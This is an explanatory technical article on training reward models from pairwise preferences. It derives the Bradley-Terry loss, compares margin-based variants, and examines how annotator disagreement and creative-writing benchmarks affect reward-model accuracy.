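# Margin-based reward-model losses for subjective preferences, compared with the Bradley-Terry loss

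## How a reward model is trained from pairwise preferences

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers train it to give higher numbers to the responses people would rank higher. Reward models come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that developers apply after pretraining to bring a language model's answers closer to what people want. A reward model's training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled with the response somebody preferred. The usual loss function derives from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Some developers add a margin to this loss, an amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's, hoping that the reward model will generalise better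 to unfamiliar text. Whether it does is hardest to assess for subjective tasks such as role-play and creative writing, where people disagree about which response is better.

### Collecting comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, especially in creative work. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, gives the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot no program can check. People have to judge the answers instead, and comparing them is the easiest reliable way to do so. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Comparisons are also often easier and more reliable than numerical scores, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning.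 An annotator comparing two responses only has to put them in order, without having to apply a 1-to-5 scale consistently across thousands of unrelated prompts.

The drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they are relative. Lambert notes that the preferred response need not be correct, since both responses to a prompt may be right or both wrong.

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta collected preference pairs for its chat models. An annotator wrote a prompt and read two responses, generated by different variants of the model at different randomness settings. The annotator had to choose one, then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a level that also covered "unsure"). Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons this way, with separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety.

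In NVIDIA's more recent procedure, three to five annotators rated each pair on a six-step scale, from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no middle option. Wang and colleagues kept the three annotations that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if even those three differed by more than two points, reasoning that the task was probably too subjective or that annotators had missed something. They also left out of reward-model training any pair whose average rounded to zero. The training data therefore contains few pairs on which people's tastes really differ.

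For training, most developers reduce all this to a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and discard the strength of the preference.

### Replacing the next-token head

A pretrained language model turns each token of a text (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The model's last layer, or head, uses a hidden state to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace this head with a linear layer that converts a hidden state into a single number. They usually apply the layer to the final token of the response, because in a left-to-right model only that token's hidden state depends on the whole text.

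The new layer is much smaller than the network under it, and training normally adjusts both. Most of what the reward model can recognise about a text therefore comes from the language model it started as. Touvron and colleagues started their reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that both would have the same knowledge. If a reward model had less knowledge than the chat model, it might give high scores to confidently stated falsehoods.

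During training, the same network scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, and only the loss function combines the two scores. After training, the network can score a single response without comparing it to another.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that a judge prefers item a to item b is a's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is the exponential of its score, then for a prompt x with responses a and b:

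P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(x, a)) / [exp(r(x, a)) + exp(r(x, b))]

Here r(x, a) is the reward model's score for response a. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, a)) leaves

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))] = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

where σ, the sigmoid function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Now let g be the reward gap, the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. The model gives the label that the annotator actually recorded a probability of σ(g).

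Maximum likelihood picks the network weights that make the whole set of recorded labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent, their joint probability is the product of σ(g) over all pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns a maximisation into a minimisation. What remains for each pair is the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(g) = log(1 + exp(−g))

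*From Approximation to Emergence* sums this up as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities and the loss unchanged. Training therefore doesn't fix an absolute level, and a response that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds that people will prefer the higher-scoring one, so a difference of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1.

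Reward gaps also add up. If *a*'s reward is 1 higher than *b*'s, and *b*'s is 1 higher than *c*'s, then *a*'s is 2 higher than *c*'s, so a 73% preference for *a* over *b* and for *b* over *c* implies an 88% preference for *a* over *c*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this assumption of transitivity among the model's limitations, along with its lack of an outcome for ties.

A pair's influence on the network's update depends on the slope of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(g) with respect to g is −(1 − σ(g)) = −σ(−g). Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with weight σ(−g), the probability the model currently gives to the opposite label.

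| Reward gap | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points gets about twenty times as much weight in the gradient as a pair that it ranks correctly by 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the same formula for this weight but describes it as largest when the two scores are similar. That is true only among correctly ranked pairs. The weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal, and it rises towards 1 as the rejected response's score climbs above the preferred one's. A mislabelled pair, or one that records a minority taste, can therefore have a large effect on training.

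Disagreement between people determines where the pulling stops. Suppose that many people judge the same pair and a share p of them prefer response a. With g now standing for a's score minus b's, the average loss is

−p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g)

and its slope is σ(g) − p. The slope is zero when σ(g) = p, that is, when

g = log(p / (1 − p))

When 75% of labels favor one response, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.10. At this gap, three quarters of the labels push it wider with a weight of 0.25 and one quarter push it narrower with a weight of 0.75, so the effects cancel. The best gap is 0.41 with 60% agreement, 2.20 with 90%, and zero with an even split. In a well-fitted reward model, the gap therefore reflects how far people agree as well as which response they prefer. Its sigmoid can be read as the predicted share of votes for the higher-scoring response, but adding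 a margin to the loss changes the best gap.

If annotators are unanimous (p = 1), no finite gap minimises the loss, because widening the gap always lowers it further. Most datasets hold only one final label per pair, which is equivalent to a unanimous vote in the loss. The network can therefore learn that opinion is divided only from many similar pairs with conflicting labels. If it memorises individual pairs instead, the loss keeps falling as the gaps on all of them widen.

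### Training runs, in 2023 and since

Developers keep these runs short, probably in part to limit memorisation. Meta's 2023 recipe used a single pass over the data, or epoch, after longer training in earlier experiments led to overfitting, in which the model kept improving on its training pairs but got worse on new ones. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe also stops at one epoch, and Wang and colleagues say that Bradley-Terry-type losses are known to overfit beyond that. They saved checkpoints and evaluated each one. For their main English reward model, they chose the checkpoint at step 200, after 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 chips or the equivalent.

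*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) trains the reward model's scoring layer in full but changes the rest of the network only through a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights.

| Recipe | Loss | Epochs | Highest learning rate | Pairs per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, 2023 | Bradley-Terry with a margin | 1 | 0.000005 for the 70-billion-parameter model, 0.00001 for smaller ones | 512 |
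| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Bradley-Terry, multiplied by preference strength | 1 | 0.000001 to 0.000003 | 128 |
| *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, 2026 | Bradley-Terry | 2 | 0.00001 | 16 per device |

The learning rate sets the size of each update, and all three recipes keep it very low to avoid damaging what the network learned in pretraining. Researchers still use the plain loss. For example, *CodeScaler* (2026) applies it unchanged to pairs of solutions to programming problems.

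The one-epoch rule has exceptions. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues trained 120 reward models for one, two or three epochs at several learning rates, and eight of the best eighteen had trained for two epochs. In late 2026, Lambert, a co-author of that study, still described one epoch as the most common practice. Comparisons between two losses are fairer when the number of epochs is tuned separately for each, since a loss that drives score gaps wider may overfit sooner.

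### Testing a reward model

The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing yields 50%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the gap between the two scores, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 5, and two losses can produce the same accuracy but gaps of very different sizes. Checking the sizes requires a calibration test, such as whether people prefer the higher-scoring response about three times in four when the gap is 1.1.

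Human disagreement also limits accuracy. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, no scorer can match a randomly chosen person more than 60% of the time. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model followed this pattern on Meta's helpfulness test. It was right on 80.7% of the pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", 67.5% of those marked "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better". Touvron and colleagues attributed the decline to annotators' subjectivity and to the fine details that separate similar responses, and they found that annotators also agreed with one another less on those pairs.

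In-domain accuracy is how often a reward model agrees with human labels on test pairs like its training data, and out-of-domain accuracy is how often it agrees on pairs unlike that data. The two are hard to compare directly because test sets differ in difficulty. Meta's helpfulness model scored 63.2% on Meta's own helpfulness test, but 72.0% on a helpfulness set from the AI company Anthropic and 80.0% on one that Stanford researchers had built from online forums. The outside pairs may have been easier, and Meta had mixed open-source preference data into the training set, so the higher scores do not mean that the model does better on unfamiliar data. It is more informative to compare two reward models on the same test, such as Meta's helpfulness test, where Meta's safety model scored only 56.2%.

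A reward model can fail on the same topic it was trained on if the criteria for a "better" response change. Wang and colleagues trained one only on programming pairs, which annotators had judged on code comments and style as well as correctness. It scored 54.8%, barely above chance, on the coding part of JudgeBench, where each pair contains one correct and one incorrect response.

RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first shared benchmark for reward models and was commonly used for several years. It consists of chosen and rejected responses in areas such as chat, safety and reasoning. It is now much less useful because top models score above 95%, and Wang and colleagues describe giveaways in the data, such as mathematics pairs in which the chosen answer always has one format and the rejected answer another. They instead used JudgeBench, which covers general knowledge, logical reasoning,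 mathematics and coding, and RM-Bench, which contains otherwise good responses with small errors and varies length and formatting. Their English reward model scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, where the previous best was 64.3%. On RM-Bench, it picked the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was longer.

RewardBench 2, the direct successor to RewardBench, has four responses per prompt in most sections, only one of them correct, which lowers chance accuracy to 25%. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas: factuality, precise instruction-following, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. The ties section is unusual because it tests the size of score gaps. Its questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", and it checks whether the gap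 between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

The choice of starting model alone can substantially change the RewardBench 2 score. With the same training data, Malik and colleagues got 64.9% from the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 72.8% from its instruction-tuned version. This 7.9-point difference is much larger than a gain of one or two points from changing the loss.

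A reward model's benchmark score also predicts its performance better in some uses than in others. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. Scores predicted results much less well for PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains the language model to raise its reward. Reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 gave similar PPO results, and some top scorers did badly because they came from a different model family than the language model being trained.

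Malik and colleagues chose questions with checkable answers for RewardBench 2 because preference labels are subjective, so a good result on it is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges role-play or fiction. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests personal preferences instead, but its ranking of reward models agreed only modestly with their usefulness in practice (the rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO). For two other personalised tests, no correlation was above 0.15.

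Developers use the trained reward model's scores to choose among candidate responses, filter training data, and provide the reward in reinforcement learning. They can also use the scores to label new pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a reinforcement-learning loop.

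## What makes a preference subjective, and how well the Bradley-Terry loss copes

The reward gap that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on p, the share of people who prefer one response to the other. People tend to call a comparison subjective when p is close to one half. But votes can split for several reasons, and reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss handle some of these cases better than others.

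### Three causes of a split vote

The two responses may be almost equally good, so that annotators choose between them more or less at random. Or some annotators may strongly prefer one response while others strongly prefer the other. Annotators may also click without reading the responses.

Suppose annotators compare two endings to a story. If both endings are competent and forgettable, annotators have no strong preference. If one is bleak and the other happy, half the annotators may love the first and hate the second, while the other half feel the reverse. The vote splits evenly in both cases, so p is 0.5 and the best reward gap is zero. Strength ratings would distinguish the cases, and so would asking the same people twice.

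| Cause of an even split | Share preferring response a | Strength ratings | Same person, asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little difference in quality | 0.5 | Mostly "slightly better", in both directions | Often switches |
| Two camps with opposite tastes | 0.5 | Mostly "much better", in both directions | Gives the same answer |
| Careless labelling | 0.5 | No pattern | No pattern |

The usual derivation of the Bradley-Terry model suits pairs of similar responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a fixed score, to which every judgement adds fresh random noise. The judge picks the response with the higher total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, the probability of picking response a is exactly σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)). The noise has the same spread for every response, so the model can only account for a split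 vote by giving the two responses similar scores.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats disagreement and noisy choices as cases of "hidden context", which is anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was, which criterion they applied, or a momentary slip. Treating the two together is useful for proofs, but they need different remedies. More votes per pair will eventually reveal a small difference in quality, and attention checks can remove careless annotators, but neither will resolve a disagreement between two groups of annotators.

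Careless labeling does the least damage when it is random. If a share p of careful readers prefer a response and a share e of labels are coin flips, the share of labels favoring that response is (1 − e)p + e/2. With 20% coin flips, 90% agreement falls to 82%, and the reward gap that minimizes the Bradley-Terry loss falls from 2.20 to 1.52. Every gap shrinks but none changes sign, so with enough data the reward model still ranks the responses correctly.

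### How much annotators disagree, and why

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes the predecessor of the HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, measured agreement between annotators with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises large disagreements most. The raw annotations scored 0.489. The team then applied much the same filter as described above for HelpSteer3-Preference. Removing outlying ratings, and the 10% of pairs on which even the closest three ratings were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping the 22% of pairs whose average rating rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Annotators had to pick a side, so each of these pairs had votes for both responses.

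The higher figures are largely due to the filter, which selects the ratings that agree. It can even make divided annotators look unanimous. If five annotators rate a pair −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3, the three closest ratings are all −3, and the pair enters the training set as "much better" for one response, although two of the five annotators preferred the other response just as strongly.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined individual annotations from two datasets, HelpSteer2 (its helpfulness ratings) and MultiPref (four annotators per pair). They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about the winner, unless every annotator had at most a slight preference. 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs diverged. Annotators had strong preferences on both sides in 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs and 11% of all MultiPref pairs.

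To find out why, three of the researchers labelled the likely causes of 50 diverging pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

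One example in the aesthetic taste category is a request for a refried-beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky", for which both responses were playful verse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences, not their mistakes. They base this on researchers' reading of 100 pairs. The researchers agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58), but their reading still makes careless labelling an unlikely main explanation.

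Agreement is lower still for fiction and poetry. For *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) paid 60 people to choose between short literary passages, 100 pairs each, with three readers for every pair. The mean Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement among more than two raters, was 0.14, and it ranged from −0.02 to 0.38 across the sets of pairs. The researchers had already removed three of the original 63 people, two for spending under ten seconds on each pair and one for failing an attention check, so carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the remaining disagreement.

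If readers have stable tastes, a model trained on one reader's choices should predict that reader's other choices. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model with the Bradley-Terry loss on 90 pairs from a single reader and tested it on the other 10. Its accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 67.7% for a model trained and tested on the majority's choices. But this comparison exaggerates the benefit of personal models, because the researchers tested after each of ten epochs and reported the best result. With ten test pairs, a model that made new random guesses at every epoch would reach about 74% this way. The majority model's test sets were about twenty times larger, so reporting the best epoch raised its score much less.

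A simpler method in the same study, logistic regression on fixed numerical representations of the passages, provides better evidence because it involved no choice of epoch. It predicted individual readers' choices better than large language models given five examples of each reader's choices (about 55% to 56%). *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found stable differences between readers, who fell into groups that consistently weighted different features of a text across several datasets of story evaluations. Literary preferences therefore seem to be partly shared and partly personal, and a model of the majority can learn only the shared part.

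### What happens to close and divided pairs in training

Reward models are less accurate on close pairs, as Llama 2's helpfulness model showed. The accuracy of Llama 2's safety model fell even more steeply on Meta's safety test, from 94.3% on pairs marked "significantly better" to 55.3% on those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". These figures can't separate small differences between responses from real disagreement among annotators, because each rating records how strongly one annotator felt, not how many others would have agreed.

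Zhang and colleagues could make the separation because they had several annotators for each pair. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model into Bradley-Terry reward models, using the majority's choice as the label. They then recorded the probability that the model assigned to the response it scored higher in each of 500 held-out pairs.

| MultiPref test pairs | Average probability for the higher-scoring response |
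|---|---|
| Annotators agreed on a winner | 0.79 |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 0.66 |
| Annotators disagreed | 0.80 |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 |

The reward model produced smaller gaps on ties, as it should, but its gaps on divided pairs were as wide as on pairs where everyone agreed. This is partly because it was trained on majority labels, which hide split votes. Training on every annotator's label separately did not solve the problem. It shrank all the gaps (the average for agreed winners fell from 0.79 to 0.67), but those on divided pairs remained similar to those on agreed ones.

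Using a small gap to predict disagreement was slightly worse than guessing on MultiPref. The AUROC, roughly the chance that a divided pair has a smaller gap than an undivided one, was 0.46 for majority labels and 0.44 for all labels, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

In theory, training on every label should bring the score gap on an evenly divided pair to zero, but on a new pair the network has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree. The two responses in a divided pair also tend to differ in obvious ways, such as one being much longer, or refusing a request that the other fulfils. If the majority across the dataset favours longer responses, the network will learn to score them higher, even on pairs where many people preferred the shorter one. This probably explains the wide gaps, though the study didn't test it.

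Disagreement can also change which response gets the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats each of the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a score function that can take any form, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs.

Suppose that 60% of readers rank three stories A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% of readers prefer A to each of the other stories. Only 40% prefer B to A, but all readers prefer B to C, so B's average win rate is 70%, compared with 60% for A. The fitted Bradley-Terry model scores B about 0.3 above A, so it predicts that 58% of readers prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

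Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Story B is nobody's last choice, and a developer who can show only one story might want it for that reason. But the score gap no longer equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other, as it should. Real datasets usually contain only a few responses to each prompt, so the ranking also depends on which comparisons the annotators happened to make.

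### Two benchmarks of creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that ordinary reward models fail on subjective tasks. It introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts (1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese) in eight genres, including fiction, poetry, scripts and role-play. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automated filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear violations of the prompt. Eleven trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of its three annotators agreed on which text was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart.

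| Type of model | Number tested | Mean accuracy | Best score in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models with a scalar score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% (English) |
| General language models, asked to pick the better text | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% (English) |
| Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning first | 3 | about 65% | 81.8% (English) |

Ying and colleagues infer that current methods mostly learn to detect objective errors, and that modelling taste may require explicit reasoning. They contrast the 52.7% with the 81.8%, but the higher figure comes from one model in one language, while the lower is an average over four models and two languages. The generative models' scores also vary widely. One model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.3% in Chinese, below all four scalar models, and another of the same size scored 73.3%.

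The scalar results also have problems. One of the four models, AceMath, is a reward model for mathematics, and its English scores match those of a much larger general-purpose model in seven of the eight genres, which suggests a copying error in the table. The paper calls the scalar models' accuracy indistinguishable from chance, but the best of them was right on 62.6% of 1,200 English pairs, far more than chance would explain.

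Results for single genres are even weaker evidence. All the role-play scores are multiples of 1/29 in English and 1/13 in Chinese, which implies only about 42 role-play pairs in total.

The benchmark also covers only part of what people mean by subjective. Its filter favours pairs on which annotators agreed, so it mainly tests shared taste on questions that facts can't settle. A reward model could score 100% without representing any disagreement.

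Bradley-Terry models do much better on a different benchmark. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories from a Reddit forum where users answer writing prompts and vote on one another's stories. They used 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing, with the more upvoted story in each pair as the chosen one. To make the votes a fairer measure, they required at least ten upvotes for each story and a substantial difference between the two. The chosen story also had to be the later one, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs by length, because the chosen story had been the longer one in 65% of them.

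The best Bradley-Terry model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 78%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, was the best of ten general language models used as judges and scored 73%. A generative reward model trained on the same pairs also scored 78% when it named the winner immediately, but 72% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

This comparison is more informative about the loss than WritingPreferenceBench, because the scalar and generative models learned from the same data. Under those conditions, the Bradley-Terry loss had no disadvantage, and explicit reasoning made the results worse. WritingPreferenceBench tested existing reward models without training them on pairs like those in the test. The models scored low, as one would expect with any loss if they had seen few judgements of creative quality.

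Data quality mattered as well as the subject. When Fein and colleagues trained smaller Bradley-Terry models on larger but less carefully filtered datasets of 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs, accuracy levelled off at 65% and 70%.

However, the same study's best reward model, trained on Reddit stories, did not generalize well to five outside sets of writing comparisons, made up largely of edited or machine-written text.

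| Outside test set | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

They also used the reward model to rank 64 machine-written stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked crowd-workers to compare the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 56.4% of the time. This is a small advantage given the gap in rank, but 10 to 13 people judged each pair, so differences in taste would also lower the figure.

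The evidence so far therefore suggests that reward models score poorly on shared taste because they lack in-domain data, rather than because of the loss. "In-domain" has to be read narrowly, since a reward model can do well on one kind of fiction and no better than chance on another. The two benchmarks can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways, including who wrote the texts and how people judged them. A direct test would train Bradley-Terry and generative models on pairs collected in the same way as WritingPreferenceBench's and compare them on its test pairs. If missing data is the cause, a new loss will help with creative writing mainly by helping models learn more from the available pairs or generalise better beyond them.

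### What a single score cannot represent

The reward model gives each response one score, so it ranks the responses to a prompt in the same order for everyone. A single score therefore can't represent two groups with opposite tastes, however much data the model is trained on. For the bleak and happy endings, any nonzero gap between the scores puts the endings in the wrong order for half the readers. A gap of zero gives the right average, but readers who were all indifferent would produce the same gap.

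A margin does not help with this. If m is the amount subtracted from the reward gap, and half the labels favour each response, the average loss is

−½ log σ(g − m) − ½ log σ(−g − m)

which is lowest at g = 0 for every value of m. What changes is how hard the labels pull against each other there. Each one pulls with weight σ(m), which is 0.5 without a margin, 0.73 for a margin of 1 and 0.95 for a margin of 3. A rating-based margin is largest when annotators feel strongly, so it strengthens the conflict most on the pairs that divide people most.

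The network may still contain some of the lost information. The linear layer that produces the score uses only one direction in the space of hidden states. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, looked for other directions by taking the difference between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses in a large set of pairs. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. Each direction can serve as a separate reward.

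With a 2-billion-parameter model, an ordinary single-score layer was right on 69% of test pairs about humour and 66% about narrative. The best of the top 100 directions reached 96% and 83%. The gains were smaller for an 8-billion-parameter model, from 89% to 95% on humour and from 84% to 91% on narrative. Part of the improvement is luck, because the researchers picked the best direction for each attribute on the test pairs themselves, and some attributes had fewer than a hundred pairs. The method can adapt to a new user by weighting the directions according to a few of that user's choices.

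Other researchers give each response a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and a divisive response has a large standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model on the full range of annotators' ratings. It picked the preferred response about as often as the Bradley-Terry model (66% on MultiPref for both), but was better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagreed, with an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.46.

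Fang and colleagues show that choices between pairs are not enough to determine both the mean and the standard deviation for each response. In their model, the probability of preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their means divided by their combined spread, so doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every probability unchanged. They solve this problem by adding two labels per response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one.

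Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of people put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean is 1 and its standard deviation is about 1. If the figures are 60% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 4, so opinion is much more divided.

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, this method raised RewardBench accuracy from 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model to as much as 82.1%. But the Bradley-Terry model was trained without the extra labels, which came from strong existing reward models and language models, so some of the gain may come from the additional supervision and not from modelling disagreement. On PPE-P, another preference test, the version that scored 82.1% on RewardBench scored 56.3%, below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

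## Margins fixed in advance or set by annotators' ratings

A margin keeps the single score per response and changes only the training loss. The developer subtracts an amount m from the reward gap g before applying the sigmoid:

loss = −log σ(g − m) = log(1 + exp(m − g))

With a margin of 3, a pair with a reward gap of 4 has the same loss as a pair with a gap of 1 would have under the plain Bradley-Terry loss. The margin is used only during training, and the trained reward model scores responses in the usual way.

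A fixed margin is the same for every pair, while a rating-based margin grows with the strength of the annotator's preference. In Lambert's example, a chosen response rated 5 out of 5 and a rejected one rated 2 give a margin of 3.

### The effect on the gradient

The derivative of the loss with respect to g is −σ(m − g). Each training step therefore pushes the two scores apart with weight σ(m − g), compared with σ(−g) under the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

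| Reward gap | Weight with no margin | Weight with a margin of 1 | Weight with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.881 |
| −1 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 |
| −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.998 |

A margin raises the weight most for pairs that the model already ranks correctly. At a gap of 3, a margin of 3 raises the weight from 0.047 to 0.5, so training keeps widening a gap that the plain loss would barely change. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points already has nearly the maximum weight of 1, so a margin hardly affects it. With a margin of 3, such a pair has only about twice the weight of one ranked correctly by 3, compared with about twenty times under the plain loss.

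If the reward model already scores the preferred response higher, widening the gap between the two scores doesn't improve accuracy on that pair. The network can even satisfy a margin without learning anything about the text, by multiplying the weights of its scoring layer by a constant greater than one, which widens every gap without changing any ranking. A margin improves accuracy only if training to meet it makes the network learn features that also help it rank other pairs. Touvron and colleagues used rating-based margins for Llama 2 because they wanted the reward model to score very different responses further apart.

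When the reward gap g is well above the margin m, the loss is approximately exp(m) × exp(−g). A fixed margin therefore multiplies the loss of every such pair by the same factor, exp(m), which AdamW, the optimiser in many of these recipes, largely cancels out. Rating-based margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 multiply the loss by about 20, 7.4, 2.7 and 1. For pairs with these large gaps, they act much like the scaled Bradley-Terry loss, which multiplies each pair's loss directly by preference strength.

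The hinge loss, max(0, m − g), is an older way to enforce a margin. Once the gap g reaches the margin m, the loss is zero and the pair no longer contributes to the gradient. At g = m, the gradient of −log σ(g − m) with respect to g still has half its maximum magnitude.

### The best gap for a divided pair

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the first of two responses, that g is its score minus the other's, and that the same margin applies whichever response wins. The average loss is

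−p log σ(g − m) − (1 − p) log σ(−g − m)

and its slope is zero when

p σ(m − g) = (1 − p) σ(m + g)

Let k = p/(1 − p), a = exp(−m) and u = exp(g). Substituting these and clearing the fractions gives a quadratic equation, au² − (k − 1)u − ka = 0. Its positive root is

exp(g) = [(k − 1) + √((k − 1)² + 4ka²)] / (2a)

With no margin, a is 1 and the formula reduces to exp(g) = k, the plain Bradley-Terry result. The values in the table below are calculated from the formula, not measured on a trained model. The last column converts the gap at m = 3 back into a vote share, as if the model had no margin.

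| Share preferring the first response | Best gap, no margin | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 | Vote share implied at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 60.1% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 | 82.5% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 91.1% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 | 97.6% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 | 99.4% |

An even split still has a best gap of zero, but a margin exaggerates small majorities. Near an even split, it multiplies the best gap by (1 + exp(m))/2, which is 1.9 for a margin of 1 and 10.5 for a margin of 3. With a margin of 3, a pair on which people divide 55 to 45 gets the gap that the plain loss would give to a split of about 82 to 18. The hinge loss exaggerates even more, since its best gap is m for any majority short of unanimity, whether 51% or 99%.

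This matters most for subjective text, where many pairs have only a small majority and chance often decides which side gets it. If readers are evenly divided over two story endings and 100 of them vote, one ending will get at least 55 votes about 37% of the time. For a 55-vote majority, the plain loss produces a score gap of 0.20, and adding a margin of 3 increases the gap to 1.55. A language model trained on scores with the larger gap would learn to strongly favour one ending because of chance.

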